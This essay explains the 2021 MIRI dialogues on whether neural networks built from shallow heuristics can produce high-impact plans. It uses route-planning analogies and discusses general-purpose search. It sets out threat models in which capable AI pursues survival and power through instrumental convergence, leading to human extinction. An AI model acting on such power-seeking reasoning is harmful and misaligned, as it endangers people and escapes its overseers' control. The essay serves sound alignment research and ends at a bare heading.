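# Can AI systems built from shallow heuristics make high-impact plans?

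## The 2021 exchange and the terms it turns on

Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, disagree about how these systems will plan. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following instructions written by a programmer, as older programs did. Some researchers think of a trained network as a very large collection of rules of thumb, each tied to some feature of the situation. Others expect sufficiently capable networks to forecast the results of each course of action and choose among them. These views lead to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do and, according to some, how dangerous they will be.

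In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, hosted a series of written conversations on Discord that repeatedly returned to this dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that alignment (getting an AI system to do what its makers intend) is extremely difficult and that the world is far from achieving it. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, alignment researchers with more hopeful views, questioned him.

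### How the phrase arose

Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first conversation on 5 September 2021. Ngo suggested that AI systems might come to understand the world much better than people do while remaining less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having fewer large-scale motivations and less ability to pursue them over long periods. He cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could handle a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". He suspected that enlarging such a model alone would not produce true artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, because the model would not learn deep enough patterns in training.

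In this usage, shallow patterns fit cases close to the training data, while deep patterns capture a structure that many different problems share. Later in the same conversation, Yudkowsky suggested testing a system on an example mildly outside its training data to see whether it fails. A shallow system might have learned the answer to 27 × 18 and still be unable to give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He then partly withdrew the illustration, because Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already shown that those two problems are very close together. Even the people using these terms found it hard to say in advance whether a pattern was shallow or deep.

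The phrase "long lists of shallow heuristics" is Shah's. He wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, and on 6 November 2021 he emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their dialogue, asking them to check that he had not misrepresented them. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* reproduces the email and the replies. Shah's wording is close to Yudkowsky's but gives a somewhat different picture. A list suggests separate entries that someone looks up one at a time, whereas Yudkowsky had spoken of patterns that interact, and many interacting patterns might do things that no single pattern does.

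### Shah's summary and Yudkowsky's corrections

Shah set out the argument in four steps:

1. Developers will very likely keep improving AI until they reach AGI. At that point either the world is destroyed, or someone uses an AI system for a pivotal act, meaning an act powerful enough to stop anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world.
2. In either case the AI system must be producing high-impact plans. The simplest way to get such plans, and so the way that developers will arrive at first, is consequentialist reasoning: forecasting what might happen, weighing the expected outcomes, and looking for obstacles and for routes round them. Without such reasoning a plan soon goes off course. Long lists of shallow heuristics, which is how Shah described the deep learning systems of the day, are unlikely to be enough.
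3. Developers select AI systems for impressive performance. This will eventually give them systems that reason in the consequentialist way, but it does not fix the goals at which the reasoning aims. Most goals also seem to favour the same means, such as survival and power (researchers call this instrumental convergence), and the pursuit of those means would lead to human extinction.
4. None of the remedies that people have suggested seems to avert this story.

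"Consequentialist" here means choosing actions by predicting their outcomes and preferring the actions whose outcomes score well. The term is unrelated to the ethical theory of consequentialism.

The bar for a "high-impact plan" is very high. In the September conversation, Yudkowsky guessed that, in the best case, it would take between three months and two years after the first AGI for too many groups to have one. A pivotal act has to happen within that window. His stand-in example was building self-replicating nanosystems that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He said that he did not plan to do this and had chosen it to show how much power a pivotal act requires. By that standard, a sound business plan or a large piece of working software would not count.

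Shah also worded step two cautiously, using "simplest" and "unlikely", and the step does not prove that heuristics cannot produce such plans. Yudkowsky had hedged similarly in September, when he told Ngo that his model of intelligence ruled out very little and that much of his concern was about what would happen first.

Yudkowsky answered Shah's email the same day. He objected to the opening, where Shah had called the four steps Yudkowsky's "main argument". He wrote that he had been answering Ngo's questions, and that other questions would have led him to emphasize different things. Shah asked what role the argument played in Yudkowsky's thinking and suggested several possibilities, from one of many independent reasons for pessimism to something he seldom thought about. Without an answer, Shah proposed to write "his argument in this particular dialogue". The Alignment Newsletter (2022) printed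 nearly those words when the summary came out in January. So refuting step two would not be enough to refute Yudkowsky's pessimism.

Yudkowsky also corrected the end of step three. Shah had written that we should expect catastrophe unless people found a way to constrain the plans' goals. Yudkowsky said that he did not divide up the problem this way and did not want to exclude other kinds of solution. He suggested writing that we should expect catastrophe "by default", and Shah adopted this wording.

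In the draft, the phrase about heuristics appeared both in step two and in a reply Shah attributed to Yudkowsky, which said that narrow AI, "aka" long lists of shallow heuristics, would probably not scale to doing alignment research better than humans. Yudkowsky rejected that reply. He wrote that an AI that did better alignment research would be dangerous because of the power of the work, however the AI did it. In the published summary, the phrase appears only in step two, which Yudkowsky had not commented on. His silence is weak evidence that he would have put the point in those terms.

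### A driver with a rulebook and a driver with a map

Two delivery drivers carry parcels from a depot to a hospital across a river. One follows a rulebook with entries such as "at the petrol station, turn left" and "for the hospital, take the bridge". Each entry is a heuristic, a rule for getting from features of a situation to a judgement or action without working out what the action would lead to.

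The other driver traces the possible routes on a map, estimates 12 minutes by the bridge, 19 by the tunnel and 25 by the ring road, and takes the bridge. This is search, which means generating several candidate actions or plans, evaluating them and keeping the best. It is also consequentialist reasoning, because she judges each route by where and when it would get her.

Yudkowsky described the same thing to Ngo in abstract terms, partly because he thought his usual terms had confused people. A function R takes a candidate x and returns its result, and a function S gives that result a score. Search means finding an x for which S(R(x)) is high. For the driver, x is a route, R(x) is the arrival time, and S scores earlier arrivals higher. The driver uses the map to predict R(x). Researchers use the term "world model" for an internal representation that a system can use in the same way to predict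 the effects of actions.

On an ordinary day both drivers take the bridge and arrive at the same time. When the bridge closes, the map driver crosses it out, so R returns no arrival for that route and her usual procedure picks the tunnel. The other driver's rulebook still lists the bridge, so he ends up at the barrier. The closure is out of distribution for him, meaning it is unlike the cases his rules came from.

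Many planners combine search with heuristics. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes the classic architecture for chess as a search function joined to an evaluation function. The search function looks ahead through possible future moves to choose the present one, as human players do in their heads. The evaluation function gives a board position a score for how good it is. If it does so by, say, counting pieces, without playing the game to the end, it is a heuristic. The map driver also uses a heuristic when she assumes that the old town is always slow and leaves it out of her comparison. Finding heuristics inside a system is therefore no evidence that the system does not search.

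### What training selects

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes numbers that encode a situation, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats these steps over many layers to produce an output. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and nobody chose their values by hand.

Gradient descent is the usual method for finding those values. Engineers run the network on examples and compute a loss L, a number that measures how far the outputs fall short of what they want. For each weight w they then calculate the slope ∂L/∂w, which gives the change in the loss for a very small change in that weight. Every weight moves a little way downhill:

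new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. After a great many rounds, the network has whatever internal arrangement the chain of small improvements led to.

Suppose the depot's manager trains a driver without ever looking into the cab. He has only the delivery times, and after each late parcel he adjusts the driver's habits slightly. Over the years she becomes punctual, but he cannot tell from his records whether she has acquired a thicker rulebook or a map of the town. Similarly, two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, whatever their internal arrangement, so the loss alone does not show which arrangement training produced. Small training steps may still lead to one much more readily than to the other.

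A policy network is a neural network that maps a situation directly to an action, with no separate program trying out alternatives. For example, a driving network might take in the street, the hour and the address, and output a turn. The definition doesn't specify how the network computes its output, so that computation could in principle include some look-ahead. Shah suggested something similar about language models on 13 November, telling Yudkowsky that a sufficiently large and deep network could carry out the steps of scientific thinking in its successive layers.

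### Why good driving does not reveal the method

Someone has to write the rules that a system follows, and that person may well have a model of the world. Yudkowsky's example in the September dialogue was a bureaucracy. People who do not trust an official to reason honestly about how to achieve a goal do the reasoning themselves and give the official a set of regulations, expecting that anyone who obeys them will bring about the desired outcome. The official need not understand the goal, because the people who wrote the regulations have already predicted what following them will do.

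The depot can do the same. A dispatcher works out the best route to every address, first with the bridge open and then with it shut, and writes down the results. The equivalent for neural networks is called amortised planning. Engineers train a network to reproduce the results of search, so that it can answer without searching. The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Similarly, the depot does the search once, in advance, and uses the results for all the deliveries that follow.

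Now the bridge closes again, and the rulebook has an entry for this. The driver following it turns off towards the tunnel at the same corner as the driver with the map. An observer on the pavement cannot tell which driver is following rules, because both methods can produce competent behaviour even when a route is blocked.

An observer could learn more by waiting for a day that the dispatcher did not foresee, such as one when the bridge and the tunnel are both shut. This requires knowing what the dispatcher foresaw, and for a network trained on much of the internet's text, it is hard to establish which cases the training covered. Failure is also ambiguous, because a driver with an out-of-date map will get stuck too. The observer could instead look inside the cab for a map. With a neural network, that means examining the weights and intermediate calculations, where a memorised map may be hard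 to recognise.

### Three questions in one sentence

Shah's sentence about heuristics runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether a rulebook of feasible size, however it came to exist, could in principle be enough to make a plan on the scale of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky allowed that shallow patterns might achieve a lot in a closed domain. He thought a "shallow mind" might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorising a great many patterns of proof and searching deeply among them, but he did not think alignment research resembled that task.

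Even where shallow heuristics would be adequate, gradient descent might produce a model of the domain if that is a more compact way to get the right outputs. It might also keep adding heuristics where a model would have worked better. On 13 November, Yudkowsky asked Shah whether a future language model that could do science would contain a goal-oriented process like the one humans use, or something else that solved the same problems. Shah expected something similar to the human process. The difference may also be a matter of degree. In a later post in *ricraz's shortform*, Ngo described a gradual spectrum from "heuristic" to "agent", on which low-level heuristics may combine into agents that pursue consequentialist goals. Shah also expected heuristics to become less shallow gradually.

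A harmful plan does the same harm however the system produced it. For example, a van that cuts through a school playground is just as dangerous whether the route came from a rulebook or a map. Yudkowsky made this kind of objection to Shah's draft, locating the danger in the work the system does. Shah emphatically agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, but he was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky because he thought such reasoning was frightening only when aimed at a bad goal.

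## Why a list of rules might fail at novel plans

According to Shah's summary, shallow heuristics would fall short because a plan made without forecasting soon goes off course. The dialogues give two other reasons: a list of rules that covered every situation might be impossibly long, and training might produce something more general before it produced such a list.

### How long the list would be

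In their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a mind could run on principles such as obedience as naturally as on goals. Yudkowsky objected that a book of regulations is much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer, because even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour in a complicated world. A hunter-gatherer looks at his situation and works out what to do. To guide him equally well, a book would need a rule of the form "if you observe this, do that" for every complication in the world, and Yudkowsky thought the number of rules would be physically unmanageable. Ngo agreed and said that his initial claim had been far too general.

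Suppose that 20 yes/no facts describe the delivery driver's situation, such as whether the bridge is open, whether it is raining and whether a parcel is fragile. Each fact doubles the number of possible situations, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. If the rulebook had a separate entry for each situation, with 50 entries to a page, it would be about 21,000 pages long. With ten more facts, it would have more than a billion entries.

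But the driver may not need a separate entry for each situation. If it rains, he turns on the wipers, and if a parcel is fragile, he straps it down. Neither fact changes what he should do about the other. If all 20 facts are like this, 20 rules cover all 1,048,576 situations.

Other facts do interact. A closed bridge normally sends the driver to the tunnel, but the tunnel bans gas cylinders, so with cylinders aboard he has to take the ring road. Twenty facts form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If only pairs interact, and each pair needs one exception, he needs 210 rules, one for each fact and one for each pair. But there are 1,140 groups of three facts and 184,756 groups of ten, so the list soon becomes unmanageably long if large groups interact. Whether heuristics are enough depends on how much the parts of a problem interact. The parts of a self-replicating nanosystem plausibly interact a great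 deal, since each has to fit the others, but nobody in the dialogues tried to measure this.

Researchers on automated planning had argued over the same question decades earlier. They used the term "universal plan" for a table that gives an action for every possible state of the world. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* explains that a system with such a table looks up the current state after each step and does what the table prescribes, rather than working out a sequence of actions in advance. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that the table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, even if filling it in takes no effort.

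Schoppers, who had coined the term "universal plan", replied in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) that real universal plans can be far smaller. His example was Blocks World, a standard toy problem in which a program rearranges blocks. With N blocks there are about Nᴺ states, but the plans grow only in proportion to N³. For ten blocks, Nᴺ is ten billion and N³ is a thousand. The plans stay smaller because their rules use variables. A rule such as "if something is on top of the block you need, move it off" applies to every block, so nobody has to write it out for each one.

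This is a good reply to Ginsberg, but it only partly supports the view that shallow heuristics will be enough. A rule about whichever block is in the way captures something that many arrangements have in common, so it is closer to what Yudkowsky called a deep pattern than to a memorised case.

Such savings also have a limit. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* proved that, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, a universal plan cannot in general be compact, quick to consult, and complete even by a weak standard all at once. The limit disappears if the plan can be enormous or can take a very long time to produce each action. Search avoids the need for an enormous plan by working out answers when they are needed instead of storing them, but this can take a very long time.

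Larger networks do not help much. Even if each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights could hold a complete rule, the network could not store one rule for every situation described by 38 yes/no facts, because those facts have about 275 billion combinations.

Exhaustive search has the same size problem as an exhaustive list of rules. A plan with 20 yes/no choices has 1,048,576 versions, and a planner who examined each one would be no better off than the reader of the 21,000-page rulebook. A planner can do better by considering only the situation she is in and discarding many plans at once. When she hears that the bridge is shut, for example, she drops every route that crosses it. The size argument therefore favours any method that uses the structure of the problem, which a good set of rules can also do to some extent.

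### How errors build up

Shah gave no figures for how soon a plan made without forecasting goes off course, but there is a simple way to make the claim exact. Suppose that a plan has n steps, that each goes wrong with probability e independently of the others, and that one wrong step ruins the plan. Then:

probability of success = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step of a plan has an independent 1% chance of failing, and a single failure ruins the plan, then a 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time and a 1,000-step plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

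Now suppose whoever carries out the plan notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Then only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the 100-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time. The 1,000-step plan succeeds about 37% of the time, the same as the 100-step plan without repairs.

A system can sometimes correct an error without forecasting. The driver with the rulebook can miss a turn, see that the river is on the wrong side, and look up what to do from there. A universal plan works the same way, since the system consults it after every step. But a driver who planned the whole route on a map and then followed her list of turns without checking where she was would never recover from a mistake. The calculation is a reason to doubt plans that nobody corrects, whether they came from rules or from forecasts.

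Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, wrote in his notes that a system that replans as events unfold has an easier task than one that must write a complete plan beforehand, because it only has to deal with the problems that are starting to appear. He still expected that a detailed plan for saving the world written by a large language model of that time would fail, because it would ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions, and include actions that worked against each other.

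Feedback also has limits. The driver might go wrong at 1% of turns in streets he knows and at 10% in a district his rules do not cover, and each further mistake can take him deeper into that district. His errors are then not independent, so the formula's estimate is too optimistic. Some errors also show up too late to repair. If the driver relies on feedback instead of predicting that the tunnel will be jammed at five o'clock, he finds out when he is already in the queue. Forecasting is most valuable where a mistake is hard to undo, and a plan on the scale of a pivotal act would probably contain several such points.

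Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known version of this argument against language models in talks from 2023 onwards. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun argued that if each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

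Critics disputed the formula's assumptions. Many token choices, such as "about" or "roughly", hardly affect whether an answer is right. If a 1,000-token answer depends on only ten decisions, and the model gets each wrong 1% of the time, the answer will be right about 90% of the time. The model also reads its own earlier output and can correct a wrong token. The same formula would predict that a mathematician fails at a long proof, but mathematicians find most of their many mistakes on rereading. Success depends on how often a model makes a serious mistake and fails to correct it. Measured success rates on long tasks reflect both how often models make mistakes and how often they correct them, so they don't show which has improved.

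LeCun preferred systems that plan with a world model, so he is close to Yudkowsky on what capable AI needs, though not on how dangerous it would be. But forecasts can go wrong in the same way, because a planner who predicts each state from her prediction of the one before will carry small mistakes forward. Leaving out detail can limit this. In fluid dynamics, for example, an engineer may only need to know the lift and drag, which a neural network can learn to predict at a coarse scale without a detailed simulation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A coarse forecast of a delivery might likewise have three stages instead of a hundred turns, leaving fewer places for mistakes to build up.

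### One pattern or many separate solutions

The arguments about size and error concern what a list of rules could do, but Yudkowsky also made a claim about what training would find. On 8 September Ngo asked him why strong general reasoners should be more common than other high-scoring systems among the minds that gradient descent might produce. Yudkowsky replied that it depended on how hard one optimised. He said that some problems require solving many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is to use overlapping patterns that apply to every one. In his view, many search methods would find such patterns before they found a separate solution to each subproblem.

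A made-up example shows how this might happen. Suppose a network needs 50 weights to store a separate solution to each subproblem. A general method needs 5,000 weights, plus 2 more to adapt it to each subproblem. For 50 subproblems, separate solutions need fewer weights, 2,500 compared with 5,100. For 1,000 subproblems, they need 50,000 and the general method needs 7,000. Training on more varied subproblems therefore favours the general method.

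Whether a general method or a set of separate solutions needs fewer resources does not settle which one training finds first. A single separate solution lowers the loss immediately, while half of a general method may not help at all. Yudkowsky's claim about which one training would find first is a judgement he offered without proof.

Yudkowsky illustrated the claim with cars. A system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. A system that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones is possible in principle, but it would take extra work to build. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that could design nanosystems without also being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people might likewise be possible, but would not come about by default.

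The example shows what happens when two tasks are almost identical, but it does not establish the disputed point, that nanosystems and people are as similar as red and blue cars. Ngo said that as long as we do not know how human abilities work, we will tend to group them together. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, or about the separate brain areas for sight and hearing, would be much more likely to assume that any mind that could see could also hear.

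Yudkowsky did have some evidence for common patterns. People design cars without having a part of the brain for car design. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many domains, but GPT-3 later generalised more widely, and with a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued for. However, he also described GPT-3 as a mass of shallow patterns, which implies that a system can cover many domains without much depth and is awkward for Yudkowsky's wider position.

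In a follow-up conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about why human planning works so far from the environment in which it evolved. Ngo thought people manage this by reflecting on their own reasoning, or because the new environments strongly resemble the old one. Yudkowsky answered that the pattern behind human planning is simple even though the brain is large, and that a very simple pattern "can generalize across weak similarities". Earlier that day, Ngo had argued that powerful abstractions become messier in the real world, which predictably makes them less applicable. Yudkowsky replied that good abstractions still hold, with some messiness around them.

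### The case for general-purpose search

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more detailed case the following year in a LessWrong post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He defined general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a fairly broad range of problems or goals and returns a plan that solves the problem or serves the goal well. The process can use constraints to narrow the options instead of drawing up complete plans and comparing them. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store may have a full calendar but a dozen stores to choose from, so she looks for a free slot first. Frozen food has to go straight home, so she favors a slot at the end of the day. Then she picks a store near wherever she will be. Each constraint rules out a large group of plans without her having to list them.

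This kind of search relies heavily on heuristics, but the planner doesn't need to have them beforehand. She can generate them by ignoring some of the constraints and using the answer to the easier problem as a guide, which Wentworth calls problem relaxation. In a maze, for example, she can ignore the walls. The shortest path is then a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line suggests which passages to try first. This works even in mazes that nobody has written rules for, so it offers a way to plan without an endless list of rules.

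Wentworth added that heuristics usually depend on the environment much more than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide for most road trips, whatever the destination. A system that has learned good heuristics for one purpose can therefore use many of them for another.

He gave several reasons why training might produce such a process. Training on many kinds of problem rewards generality. He also thought it favours compact solutions, because a solution that depends on fewer weights leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it. A search procedure can also call itself to solve subproblems. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can look for a route to Sacramento and another onwards from there. The same procedure can find all of these routes if it accepts any start and destination.

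Ivan Vendrov had argued against this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He pointed out that networks run on a fixed amount of computation and that search uses up computation and memory. He also denied that gradient descent strongly favours short programs. In the comments under Wentworth's post, Vendrov wrote that problem relaxation had moved him substantially towards expecting some form of internal search, but he kept his objection about compactness. He argued that if most of a model's weights were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 or 100, but in practice they managed a factor of about 2 before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that a solution with half its directions free would already be very broad, and that the freedom might be spread across the weights so that engineers couldn't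 delete any particular weight.

Vendrov also thought that the argument about search calling on itself applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back in. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, although it can sometimes learn shortcuts that replace many steps with a few. This objection is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning, because it can use its earlier output in later steps.

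In another comment, Thane Ruthenis made a point that Wentworth agreed he had missed. Agents in the real world often face situations where they could not have memorised even a roughly correct response. If failure is fatal, this directly pressures them to become more general. For a neural network, the strength of this pressure depends on how often it encounters something new in training.

### Gradual or sudden change

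Ngo doubted that the ability to plan is all or nothing. In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, he said that reasoning about how to affect the world to achieve goals is something "you can have a little bit of", and that how much a system has might depend on its training data. He imagined an AI trained to run scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It might be very good at these and still forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it in long-term memory.

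Yudkowsky recalled a language model, Transformer-XL, whose developers had trained it on stretches of about 380 tokens and found it could handle about 4,000. This tenfold extension did not surprise Ngo. He said a hundredfold extension would surprise him a little, while Yudkowsky said it would not surprise him. Yudkowsky thought the amount of causal reasoning in general mattered less than the underlying facilities. For example, someone in the 16th century would have found making one mRNA vaccine almost as hard as making millions.

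Shah, who also expected gradual change, thought that steadily deepening heuristics would eventually lead to the sorts of plans Yudkowsky called consequentialist. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change in kind. The version in the Alignment Newsletter kept both statements. Yudkowsky quoted the passage back to Shah without saying whether it described him correctly, and asked how, concretely, a safely narrow AI would help with alignment research. In his notes, Soares explicitly predicted a "phase shift", before which shallow systems could neither save the world nor destroy it.

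Shah answered Yudkowsky's question with examples. An AI assistant might give understandable names to the parts of a neural network, rewrite the network as readable code, or look for inputs that make it misbehave. He thought it plausible that an AI could do all this without being very general or consequentialist. Yudkowsky said he had similar ideas on his own list and did not expect them to be enough.

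These views lead to different predictions. If Yudkowsky is right, a system trained hard enough on varied problems should do well at tasks it wasn't trained on, and attempts to develop one ability without related ones should often fail. If Wentworth is right too, engineers should be able to give such a system a new goal and find that the same machinery pursues it. On Ngo's view, a system's abilities should depend on its training data, and it should be weak at kinds or lengths of task that the data lacked. On Shah's view, AI systems should handle steadily longer and less familiar plans, and many of the intermediate systems should be useful. If Soares is right, there should be little progress on plans that could change the world until the shift comes, and rapid progress afterwards.

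A graph of progress may not be enough to tell whether a change was gradual or sudden. Suppose heuristics improve steadily, so that the reliability of each step rises from 95% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The success rate of a 100-step plan then goes from 0.6% to 37% to 90%, which could easily look like a phase shift even though the system's method has not changed. Sudden changes can also look gradual. A network might acquire each of a thousand small abilities abruptly but at different times, and its average score would still climb smoothly.

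## Whether consequentialism lies in the plan, the system or its training

The driver with the rulebook makes no forecasts. He still delivers his parcels because a dispatcher once worked out where each route would lead. If "consequentialist" describes only the reasoning a driver does on the road, he is not one. He might still count as one because of the process that produced his rules, or because his routes lead so reliably to the right address.

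In their second conversation, on 8 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky used "consequentialism" differently. Ngo applied it to systems, and his summary defined it as having problem-solving skills and using them to choose actions that achieve goals. Yudkowsky applied it to anything that finds its way to particular outcomes. Soares headed his notes on Yudkowsky's view "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition".

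Shah's claim that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning depends on what "consequentialist" means. If every plan that works is consequentialist by definition, the claim is hard to deny but doesn't explain how a neural network comes up with such a plan. If the word refers to forecasting inside the system, the claim could be false.

### A cat that learns from its misses

Ngo began with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. He said it does impressive work, but he would call this pattern recognition rather than a search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that no animal is only a visual cortex. A cat also has to find movements that will catch the mouse.

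Ngo suggested that most of a cat's consequentialism happens between its visual cortex and its motor cortex. Yudkowsky disagreed. He had never read that cats have the imagination to plan across many domains, so he did not expect to find a planner in any one part of the brain. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, he said, the failure may adjust small pieces throughout its brain. On the next hunt, those pieces respond by a kind of pattern lookup, with no obvious search in any of them. The lookups all help the cat catch the mouse because earlier hunts adjusted them that way.

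Suppose a mouse runs at one metre per second and a cat's leap lasts 0.3 seconds, so the cat has to aim 30 centimetres ahead of the mouse. At first the cat aims only 10 centimetres ahead and lands behind it. After each miss it aims slightly further ahead, until it reaches 30 centimetres. The cat now behaves as if it had multiplied speed by time, but it is only using a stored number. If the next mouse runs at two metres per second, the cat will miss until it has adjusted that number. A cat that did the multiplication would aim 60 centimetres ahead on its first attempt.

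Yudkowsky warned that someone could inspect every neuron for consequentialism and fail to find it. He still inferred from behaviour that it was there, because a human moved from one environment to a different one gets food in both. Something inside the human, he reasoned, must in effect be searching for movements that lead to food, whatever else it does.

Gradient descent can change a network in response to its failures, as missed mice change the cat. A network made entirely of heuristics would then be consequentialist in the training sense, because training kept the heuristics that led to good results. Yudkowsky allowed that "zillions of shallow patterns" might overlap and combine into a consequentialist that could design nanosystems without ever learning about humans. He did not expect this, but he counted it among the more plausible lucky surprises. He was therefore not treating shallow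 patterns and consequentialism as opposites, whereas Shah's summary does.

Ngo proposed that animals have three levels of consequentialism: evolution, learning from reward, and planning. Yudkowsky preferred to say that evolution had produced two kinds of local rule, one that adjusts behaviour after success or failure and one that searches through imagined plans. Humans do more of this explicit searching, he said, which is part of why they have spaceships and cats do not. He saw consequentialism in cats too, but thought that search inside the system made a large difference to what an animal could achieve.

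### "Nonwet water"

Ngo then returned to the visual cortex, which can recognise objects without being consequentialist about which ones it recognises. He asked why a planning system couldn't likewise be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan, unlike a label such as "mouse", is a path through time to some outcome. In his view, the work itself is consequentialist, whatever system does it.

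The reference to water comes from a story the physicist Richard Feynman told about students he met in Brazil. They had learned that light becomes polarised when it reflects off "a medium with an index", but did not realise that this applied to sunlight reflecting off the sea. Yudkowsky thought people were making the same mistake about consequentialism, because they knew the formal description but did not recognise examples of it.

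Yudkowsky had tried to leave minds out of the question by asking people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine doesn't think or compare options, but its outputs still steer the future towards paperclips. When an imaginary critic asked about plans whose outcomes don't score high on any measure, he replied that anyone content with those plans might as well lie on the ground twitching at random.

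Soares gave the more ordinary example of a plan for founding and managing a company that brings its owner wealth and acclaim virtually every time anyone carries it out. To work so reliably, the plan must include ways to notice and respond to competitors and other obstacles. Those parts keep the plan working when obstacles arise, whether or not a mind with goals wrote it.

Suppose a journey passes 20 junctions with three exits each, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible lists of turns. If 1,000 of them end at the hospital, a random list has about one chance in 3.5 million of getting the parcel there. Because chance is so unlikely to produce a working list, Yudkowsky is right that a working plan is evidence of some process that favoured its outcome. Shah's contrast between heuristics and forecasting is about which process produced the plan, and a good plan is no better evidence of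 that than good driving is.

### A planner for hypothetical problems

Ngo still thought that consequentialist plans should be distinguished from consequentialist systems. He described a system that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. If the system is given a situation it is not in, its plan is still consequentialist, because the plan would work if someone in that situation followed it. But the system is not trying to bring anything about in the world it is actually in.

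Yudkowsky accepted that a planner whose goals concerned only hypothetical situations was a coherent thing to build and might be noticeably less dangerous. He doubted that training would produce one, because a network trained only on hypothetical situations need not end up with goals limited to them. He pointed out that natural selection rewarded only passing on genes, yet did not produce animals that explicitly aim to do so. Even if training did produce such a planner, someone could get it to plan for the real world, without changing anything inside it, by describing the real world to it as a hypothetical case.

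Soares observed that describing a plan still differed from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that one line of code could remove the difference. Later that month, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he responded similarly to Ngo, whose draft had mentioned an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky thought that such a system's thinking could hardly differ much from an agent's, because adding an external switch that connects its outputs to a motor makes it an agent.

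The route planner on a phone is close to what Ngo had in mind. It finds the fastest way between any two addresses, even for journeys nobody means to make, and nothing in it favours someone actually arriving. If an engineer connects it to a self-driving van, the van heads for a destination using the same search, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that the machinery is the same in both cases. But the planner did nothing to bring about that connection, which also supports Ngo's view that finding plans and pursuing goals are separate properties.

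### What the concept rules out

By this stage the word "consequentialism" covered cats, time machines and phone software, and Ngo doubted that anything so broad could support confident forecasts. When he next talked with Yudkowsky, he asked what the underlying theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky regarded consequentialism as a simplified version of expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For example, a 90% chance of something worth 10 beats a 50% chance of something worth 15, because 9 is more than 7.5.

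Yudkowsky offered several predictions. One was that someone who wants money will look for a way round a new regulation that blocks their way of making it. Another was that an AI trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes and the possible paths to them, and to divide its limited resources accordingly. Ngo replied that nobody could check the prediction about AI yet, and that he had asked for predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky answered that most of the theory's predictions are already common sense, so they never look like discoveries. He added that the theory could be tested on only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and that everyone had already seen what those do.

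Their exchange about moral instincts shows why Ngo was uneasy. He mentioned the instinct not to kill, which people do not experience as a means to a goal. Yudkowsky replied that this reflected people's poor understanding of their own consequentialist structure, "not a departure from consequentialist structure". He may be right, since evolution could have favoured an instinct for its effects without making people aware of those effects. But if an action taken with no thought of consequences still counts as consequentialist, it is hard to name behaviour that would count against the theory.

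After MIRI published the conversations, Ngo put the complaint more sharply. He wrote that expected utility theory is well defined in a few artificial settings, but that beyond them he could not tell whether Yudkowsky was applying a theory or an evocative metaphor. He compared it to using fluid dynamics to explain the economy on the grounds that money flows. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was holding the idea to the wrong standard, since nobody judges calculus by whether it predicts a new planet. He thought the useful question was how we know that a particular thing in the world resembles the abstraction.

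A reader then suggested the kind of test that Ngo wanted. Many bacteria can turn substance A into substance B and also B back into A. If natural selection has made them efficient, they should shut down one of the two pathways rather than waste energy converting A to B and back. A biologist can check this, because the wasted energy is measurable. A positive result would still only show that selection had removed waste from an organism that doesn't imagine plans.

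### Selection, control and optimisers

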